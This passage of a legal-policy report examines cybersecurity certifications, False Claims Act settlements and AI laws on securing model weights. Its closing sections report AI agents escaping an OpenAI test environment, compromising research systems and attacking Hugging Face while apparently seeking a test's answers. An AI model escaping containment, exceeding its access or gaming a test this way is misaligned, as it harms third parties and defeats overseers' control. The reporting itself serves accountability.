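- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against more capable attackers, and government staff carry out the assessment.

The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to expand the use of outside assessors a year later. A company at Level 2 can pass conditionally with a score of at least 88 if it meets all of the most important requirements, but it must close the remaining gaps within 180 days.

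Every company must also name an "affirming official", a senior person responsible for its compliance. The official affirms in the Pentagon's database that the company has implemented the requirements for its level and will maintain them. The official does this after each assessment and again every year, even if an outside assessor has approved the company's security.

Unlike an ordinary security statement, this affirmation includes a promise about the future and must be renewed every year, so it cannot stay in force unchecked for three years the way SolarWinds' page did. It also makes scienter easier to investigate, because one named person has vouched for the facts. A careful official will ask the engineers for evidence before signing, since signing without it may show the reckless disregard that the Act treats as knowledge.

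### LOGZONE

LOGZONE, a small logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, managed inventory and facilities for a Navy oceanography command. It won one contract in March 2021 and another in November 2022. In October 2021 it reported a security score of 110, the score for meeting every requirement.

In February 2024 a Pentagon audit team gave LOGZONE a score of -170. The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) describes this as a swing of 280 points. Because each requirement is worth at most five points, the company must have failed at least 56 of the 110 requirements.

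The Justice Department alleged that LOGZONE billed the Navy under two contracts from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it had not put the required cybersecurity controls in place. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* explains that both contracts required the company to have the controls and to report its score. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the claims. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are "allegations only" and that nobody has determined liability.

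LOGZONE had received about $682,000 under the two contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026), so it agreed to return almost three-quarters of its revenue from them. Half of the settlement, $253,572, was restitution. A trial court that accepted the restitution figure as the government's loss would have tripled it to $760,716, more than the Navy had paid LOGZONE in total, and added penalties for each invoice.

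How the two sides arrived at $253,572 isn't public. The Navy apparently got the inventory services it paid for, and LOGZONE did not sell cybersecurity, so the company could have argued at trial that the Navy lost little or nothing. The government could have replied that it had paid for a contractor that would also protect defence information and did not get one.

The audit is strong but not quite conclusive evidence that LOGZONE's score was false. The auditors arrived more than two years after the company reported its 110, and its network security could have worsened in that time, though a drop of 280 points is hard to imagine. The audit also doesn't show what LOGZONE's managers believed in 2021. Perhaps someone at the small company misunderstood the requirements, although a person who claims a perfect score without checking may well be reckless.

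The alleged false claims continued for 13 months after the Pentagon's auditors reported the failures in February 2024. LOGZONE could hardly claim ignorance after that report, which would have helped the government prove knowledge but could also have made materiality harder to prove. If the Navy officials who approved the invoices knew about the audit and still paid in full, LOGZONE could have cited *Escobar* to argue that the controls did not matter to them. The officials may not have known, or they may have kept paying because they needed the services while LOGZONE fixed its network. The settlement did not resolve these questions.

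No whistleblower started the case. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the government pursued LOGZONE without any data breach or other security incident. The government could do so because it and LOGZONE had both scored the same list of controls.

### Other settlements

Cisco, a network equipment maker, reached the first widely reported settlement of this kind in July 2019. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish reseller of Cisco products, had warned in 2008 that hackers could take over Cisco's video-surveillance software. Cisco kept selling the software to public agencies, and Glenn filed a whistleblower suit in 2011. In October 2021 the Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to bring more such cases.

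| Company, date and payment | Alleged falsehood | Breach | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, July 2019, $8.6 million | Sold surveillance software with a serious flaw it knew about | None known, according to Cisco | Employee of a reseller |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022, $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts | None in the settlement announcement | Former head of cybersecurity compliance |
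| MORSECORP, March 2025, $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104; a consultant found -142 | None alleged | Whistleblower from its own staff |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025, $8.4 million | Billed for defence work without the required security plan and controls | None alleged | Former director of engineering |
| Illumina, July 2025, $9.8 million | Claimed that gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software met security standards | Not part of the allegations | Former executive |
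| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025, $875,000 | Reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" or "virtual" computer system | None alleged | Members of its cybersecurity staff |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026, $2,042,518 | Billed while one network lacked required controls | None alleged | Former employee |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026, $13 million | Billed without required security plans and cloud safeguards | None reported | Former director of cybersecurity |

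MORSECORP and Georgia Tech reported the scores most like LOGZONE's. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, learned from its consultant in July 2022 that its real score was -142. It did not correct the score of 104 in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The consultant's report made it very hard for the company to deny knowing that the score was wrong, at least for claims made after July 2022.

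According to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, the government alleged that Georgia Tech's score of 98 was false in a different way, because it described an environment that did not correspond to any system used for the contracts. The government also alleged that the university had failed to install antivirus software on computers in a laboratory that did cyber-defence research for the Pentagon. An attestation about an AI developer's "model storage" could similarly fail to match the systems in use unless someone specified which servers it covered.

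Illumina sold a product instead of holding the government's data. GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses* describes allegations that for seven years the company sold sequencing systems with known vulnerabilities while claiming they met recognised security standards. The lawsuit was filed in September 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*, and settled less than two years later.

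The Honeywell case took about four years. Former employee Rachel Tenney's lawsuit has a 2022 case number, but the alleged violations continued until December 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Whistleblower suits are filed under seal, so a company may not learn of the accusation for some time, and a security weakness can remain unfixed during the investigation.

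Buying a company can mean taking on liability for its past conduct. Ingersoll Rand, which acquired ILC Dover in June 2024, said it discovered the problem after the purchase and fixed it by October (Starks 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). ILC still had to pay for conduct that began in 2018. Alston & Bird reported that the Raytheon settlement covered 29 contracts and subcontracts. All the alleged conduct took place before Nightwing acquired the business in 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

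The whistleblowers in the Raytheon, Illumina, Honeywell and ILC cases received 18 to 20 per cent of the settlements. Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, received $2.35 million. Such rewards give the people who know most about false claims a reason to report them, and may make security chiefs less willing to sign false claims. The rewards could also tempt employees to collect evidence for a lawsuit when promptly warning the company would get the problem fixed sooner.

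Companies can report themselves too. The defence contractor Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in July 2025, and the Department of Justice gave them credit for voluntary disclosures, according to its *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. According to Shumaker, they reportedly paid about one and a half times the government's loss, while companies that settle typically pay double. That discount may not persuade a company that expects nobody to discover its false score, but it becomes more attractive when discovery seems more likely, such as when an audit is due or a security engineer has just resigned.

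Shumaker reports that the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. That was less than one per cent of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the False Claims Act that year.

### Misrepresentation, noncompliance and breaches

Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, has said the department is not trying to punish victims of data breaches. According to Shumaker's paraphrase, its cases are about companies that misrepresent their practices to the government when they claim to comply.

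The settlements support the first part of her statement. Most of the companies in the table had apparently suffered no relevant breach, and the government did not need one to obtain a settlement.

The distinction between misrepresentation and weak security is less clear. LOGZONE, MORSECORP and Georgia Tech reported specific scores, but the announcement about Honeywell identifies no false score or signed statement. It alleges that the company "submitted false claims for payment by failing to comply" with the required controls. On that account, the claims were false because Honeywell's security was weaker than its contract required. Benjamin Wallace, the U.S. attorney in the ILC case, sounded more like a security regulator than a prosecutor of false statements when he said that the best response to cyberattacks was to prevent them.

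The False Claims Act can come close to making government contractors liable for poor security, but only if the contract requires security controls, the company knows that it lacks them, and the gap matters to the government's decision to pay. A company that failed to protect its data without breaking any promise to the government would not be liable. An AI developer that accepted such a contract would face the same rules for the systems the contract covered.

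It is uncertain how far courts would accept the Justice Department's theory, because the companies settled. A company may settle even when the government's case is weak, to keep its government business or avoid the risk of triple damages. Such agreements normally state that the company does not admit liability. MORSECORP was a partial exception, because it admitted and accepted responsibility for a list of facts, according to GSA OIG's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. These included that it had used an email host without ensuring that the host met the required security standard. But the admissions did not lead to a court ruling on what the Act means.

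The Aerojet case produced a court ruling on materiality. Brian Markus, who had run cybersecurity compliance at the rocket-engine maker, sued in 2015. Aerojet argued that it had told the government about some of its shortcomings and that officials kept awarding it contracts. In 2019 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. He thought officials might have acted differently if they had known how far the company was from compliance, so partial disclosure did not settle the question of materiality.

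In 2022 the same judge allowed a fraudulent-inducement claim to go to a jury. Aerojet settled for $9 million on the second day of the trial. The Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* describes the claims as allegations. The department had left Markus to litigate the case himself, and he received $2.61 million, or 29 per cent of the settlement.

### The challenge to whistleblower suits

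Without whistleblowers like Markus, the government might never have heard about most of these cases. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. The case did not involve cybersecurity, but her reasoning would apply to any whistleblower who sues under the Act.

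Mizelle relied on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which controls how people become officers of the United States. She thought that only a properly appointed officer could sue in the government's name for money owed to it, and whistleblowers bring these suits by filing a complaint, without being appointed.

The Eleventh Circuit appeals court unanimously reversed her ruling on 1 September 2026, the day the Justice Department announced the Honeywell settlement. The judges reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a whistleblower has a role in only one case. According to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), four other appeals courts had already rejected the challenge.

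Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026) explains that the dispute continues because the court sent the case back to Florida to decide challenges under two other parts of the Constitution. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Opponents argue that a private person with a financial stake should not decide when to enforce federal law. Defenders reply that the Justice Department can take over a qui tam suit or ask the court to dismiss it, and that Congress has passed laws with similar rewards since 1789.

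The Third Circuit heard the same challenge in March 2026 and had not decided it by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that some Fifth Circuit judges have invited a new challenge there. Three Supreme Court justices expressed interest in the question in 2023.

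If the challenge eventually succeeded, false claims would still be illegal, and the government itself could still sue companies like LOGZONE, but it would first have to find them. An audit can uncover a false score, but the Pentagon cannot audit each of its tens of thousands of contractors every year. CMMC's outside assessors would help, although they rely on what the company shows them.

### The charges against Danielle Hillmer

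Federal prosecutors say that Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a company that sold a cloud-computing platform to federal agencies, deliberately misled such assessors. A grand jury in Washington indicted her on 9 December 2025. The indictment does not name her employer, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

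Cloud companies that hold federal data need authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme with Low, Moderate and High levels. An approved outside firm assesses whether the company has the required controls, and officials rely on the firm's reports. Hillmer oversaw these assessments for her employer's platform, which the Army used under contract for payroll, pensions and benefits.

Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 she falsely represented that the platform met the High level and separate Pentagon requirements. Documents sent to the assessors described controls such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented". An employee had allegedly warned her repeatedly that the platform did not comply, and an outside firm had found more than 100 unmet requirements. According to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor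 Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), she also told others to hide the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations.

She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the government and two of obstructing a federal audit. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, major fraud up to ten, and each obstruction count up to five.

Unlike the charge against Uber's Joseph Sullivan, the obstruction charges do not require a pending proceeding before a federal agency. Section 1516 of the criminal code protects the work of a "federal auditor", which Congress defined to include people who carry out audits or quality inspections on the government's behalf under a contract. The indictment treats the private FedRAMP assessors as federal auditors. If courts accept that reading, an executive can commit a federal crime by deceiving a private inspector, as long as the inspector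 counts as working for the government and enough federal money is involved. The law would not cover a review that a company commissioned only for itself.

*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) may also make the fraud charges easier to prove. The Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract by lying about something important can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the customer a financial loss. Prosecutors would therefore not have to show that the Army got a worse payroll system than it paid for.

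Hillmer argued that the indictment was too vague for her to prepare a defence, and asked for a list of the false statements the government would try to prove. Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused on 17 June 2026 (*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*). The government had identified the documents and five groups of controls, including the use of hardware tokens for logging in. It had also handed over the outside firm's report and the company's spreadsheets tracking the controls it had put in place. AliKhan thought this was enough for Hillmer to understand the accusations, even though the evidence ran to more than 17 million pages.

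The ruling did not decide whether any of the charges were true. They were still pending at the time, and the law presumes Hillmer innocent. But the ruling shows how a detailed certification can help prosecutors, who can match each control described as "fully implemented" to a spreadsheet.

### New York's annual certification

New York requires some companies to certify their security even if they receive no public money. Under a regulation that took effect in 2017, banks, insurers and other finance firms licensed or supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) must maintain a cybersecurity programme and report to DFS on their compliance every year.

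At first a firm had to certify that it complied. DFS changed the rule in November 2023, and a firm must now either certify that it materially complied with the regulation throughout the previous calendar year or acknowledge in writing that it did not. A firm that acknowledges noncompliance must identify the requirements it missed and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. In either case, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign the document, and the firm must keep the supporting evidence for five years.

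The second document gives a firm with weak security a lawful way to answer. Before 2023, a CISO who knew that one control was missing could either sign a false certification or leave the firm without the document that DFS required. Now the CISO can report the gap. DFS may still penalise the firm for it, but the signers do not have to make a false statement.

National Securities Corporation, a stockbroker that also sold insurance in New York, paid DFS $3 million in April 2021. Intruders had broken into its systems, including employees' email accounts, four times between 2018 and 2020, and the company had failed to report two of the break-ins to DFS. DFS also found that the company had neither fully introduced multi-factor authentication nor approved an equivalent, though the regulation required one or the other. The company had certified its compliance for 2019, and DFS concluded that the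 certification was false.

The penalty covered the missing control and the unreported incidents as well as the certification, so we can't tell how much DFS would have fined the company for the false certification alone. National Securities agreed to the order, and no court reviewed the findings. But DFS already had authority over the company, and its own regulation required the certification, so it did not have to find an invoice, calculate a loss to the government or wait for a whistleblower.

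## Laws that make AI developers describe their security, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required a senior officer at each AI developer it covered to sign a statement that the company complied with safety rules, including rules on protecting model weights. The statement would have resembled the annual certification that New York's finance firms give. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure their weights and forbids them to mislead anyone about it, but it doesn't require an officer to sign a statement of compliance.

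### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

Wiener introduced his bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and others likely to perform as well. The version of 8 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. It then had to explain its reasons to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, in a certification "under penalty of perjury".

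Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have been a crime. The bill would also have protected developers that made a good-faith error, if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the bill's other requirements.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the weights from theft, including theft by well-resourced attackers such as those who work for states. It also had to send the agency an annual certification of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

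Neither document was quite a pre-training attestation about weight security. The sworn one came before training but dealt with what the model would be able to do, and submitting it exempted the developer from the bill's weight-security rule. A developer that did have to secure its weights before training would have certified each year, on a date the agency chose, that it had done so.

Wiener announced the removal of the perjury provision on 15 August 2024, in a large package of amendments. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General because the amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. The bill no longer created any new crime. An officer who lied might still have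 broken California's existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Calvin wrote that the new statements conformed with that law.

Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lies. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's*, Wiener acknowledged that many of the amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and "many others in the industry". He was describing the amendments as a whole, so his remark does not show which company wanted the perjury provision removed.

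The California Legislature's final text, dated 3 September, was in some ways more demanding than the April draft. It would have required every developer of a covered model to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training. Each developer would also have had to publish a redacted safety protocol describing in detail how it would meet its obligations, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

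The officer who signed the statement of compliance had to describe how they had verified it, including the documents they had reviewed, the tests that supported it and any outsiders they had relied on. In a later dispute, that description would have been good evidence of what the officer knew. But the first statement was not due until 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and by then the weights might have existed for months.

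The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. Most models covered by the bill would have cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation would usually have exceeded $10 million. But after the August amendments, these penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a false statement about security had been discovered before anyone exploited the weakness, the Attorney General might have obtained only a court order.

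Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024. In the passages of his veto message quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and commissioned a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB 53.

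### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started training one that they intend to take past that level. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

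A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. The seventh is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The Act does not define "unreleased", which most naturally covers any weights the developer has not made public, including those of a model that customers use online. A developer could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on the market, but both readings include weights that are still in training.

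The Act sets no minimum level of protection. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the Act's security provisions "partial". Developers do not have to say which attackers they are preparing for, hire anyone to attempt a break-in or submit to an independent audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

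The developer must, however, comply with its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. If a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every access to the weights, but lets engineers in alone, it breaks the law even if it never claims to have kept the promise. SB 53 therefore creates some liability for weak security as well as for false statements, but the standard is whatever the developer chose to promise.

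That gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise little. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and an older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which may go further than the law requires. If Anthropic broke a commitment that appeared only in the voluntary policy, it would not be violating its framework, but it could still be liable for a false statement about that commitment.

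The framework is not specific to any one training run. The developer must review it at least once a year and, after making a material change, must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When a run begins, the public can therefore read a general description of the company's security, but it may be months old. A company could relax its protections just before the run and publish the change after training had started.

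The developer must also issue a separate transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer need not issue a report for a model it keeps for its own use, but a large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

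### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

Neither ban is limited to public statements, so a false letter to a private safety reviewer could violate them. The second ban would fit well if a large developer falsely attested, before training a model, that it was following the security section of its framework. It would be easier to dispute whether the first ban applied. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident involving a frontier model. A developer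 could dispute whether a statement about protecting a model that did not exist yet concerned a risk from "its frontier models".

The Act exempts a statement if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A CISO whose careful inventory missed one server probably meets both conditions. A CISO who sincerely believes that every copy of the weights is encrypted, but has never asked anyone to check, may fail the reasonableness condition. That makes the standard closer to negligence than to fraud, so the state would not have to prove that anyone lied. The Act does not specify whether the state or the developer must prove that the exemption applies.

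SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, and investigators could later compare it with the facts. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not expressly entitle the Attorney General to see the full text on request, though the office has general powers to investigate.

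The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Some summaries still list the $10 million maximum from an earlier version. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a false claim repeated in three documents would count once or three times.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. To act against a smaller company, California would have to use another law, such as its general statute on unfair competition.

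Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Customers cannot, nor can whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act allowed Aerojet's former compliance chief to do.

### Who can report a violation

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

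The definition of a covered employee is narrow, including only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, according to the Assembly committee, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the changes for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies, because the whistleblower section counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A salesperson who overhears that the published framework is false probably doesn't qualify, but California's ordinary whistleblower law may still protect them.

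Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not reward employees for revealing false statements.

### New York's RAISE Act

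New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's law. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, which the state's attorney general can seek for false statements as well as for missing reports.

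The amended Act largely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, and their report on each model is due by the model's release. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. These duties begin on 1 January 2027.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will receive the incident reports, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. DFS already fines finance firms for false cybersecurity certifications, so it has more experience with such statements than California's emergency managers have. But legislators took the Act's disclosure rules from California and did not require AI developers to file the signed annual certification that DFS requires from banks.

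Illinois has since passed a third law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The EU's duty to secure a model

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A provider with poor security can violate the Act even if it has described that security honestly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

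A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, providers should set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker, including insiders, their protections are meant to stop. They must then adopt measures that meet the goal and keep those measures in place until they publish the model's weights or securely delete them. The protections can be lighter early in training and grow in stages as the model becomes more capable.

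Each provider that follows the code also sends the EU's AI Office a report on its model. In it, the provider states its security goal, describes its protections and how they meet that goal, and explains how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. This is much closer to an attestation than a Californian framework is, because it describes the security of one model to a regulator. But the report is due when the provider puts the model on the market, and can sometimes arrive up to 15 working days later.

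The European Commission may learn of a model before its training ends, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the code, the provider must have its general safety framework ready within four weeks of that notice. Neither deadline prevents the provider from starting to train.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

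Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

| Law | Statement that covers weight security | When it is due | Maximum penalty |
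| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Published protocol; statement signed by a senior officer | Protocol before training; statement within 30 days of first wider use or release, then yearly | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 | Published framework | At all times, with a yearly review; model report by release | $1 million per violation |
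| RAISE Act, as amended | Published framework | From January 2027; model report by release | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for providers that follow the code | Confidential report on each model | By release, or up to 15 working days later | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A release-day deadline for describing a model's security suits risks that begin when customers get access to the model. But thieves can steal the weights earlier, because developers save copies throughout training, so a description due only at release may come after the theft. Of the measures in the table, only the vetoed bill would have required developers to publish a security document before each new training run.

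### Complaints about OpenAI

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the high-risk level, without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

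The dispute shows a problem with enforcing promises that companies write for themselves. A vague framework gives the developer a plausible defence if the state accuses it of breaking a promise, and helps it argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable. A regulator could avoid this by writing the questions itself, as the Pentagon does with its list of 110 security requirements.

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, which was easier to check. It alleged that, for its latest models, OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation concerned the security of model weights, and the group could not take either to court under SB 53.

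In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, because the Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Act applies the same condition to a theft of weights. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener called the omission a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

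OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state has sued OpenAI over the attack, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

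### Federal efforts to override state laws

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and make compliance hardest for start-ups. That argument is weaker against SB 53 than against many state laws, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York copied much of its text.

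An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advised California on how to carry it out. The report called for a stronger system of outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

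A company or the Justice Department could also argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing developers to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought those reports forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer might make a similar argument against having to explain which AI risks it considers catastrophic. It would have more difficulty challenging the clause on model weights, because who can copy a file and whether the company encrypts it are matters of fact. The ban on false statements would be even harder to challenge, because a company can comply with it by saying nothing.

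## Lawsuits and securities filings that test AI developers' statements, 2026

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that its public assurances about how it tests its models were misleading. Four months earlier, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the public a good deal about its testing, whereas a developer that stays silent cannot violate a ban on false statements.

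The suit resembles the FTC's cases against Zoom and GoDaddy, but some of OpenAI's assurances were about containing its own models. Florida and a group of non-profits have also sued frontier developers, on different grounds. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which would make it liable to investors even for some honest mistakes.

### The July incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, exposing five customer datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

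OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. In a report of 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The two sides therefore agree on the outline of what happened, but dispute whether OpenAI had misled people beforehand and whether it should have run such tests in that environment.

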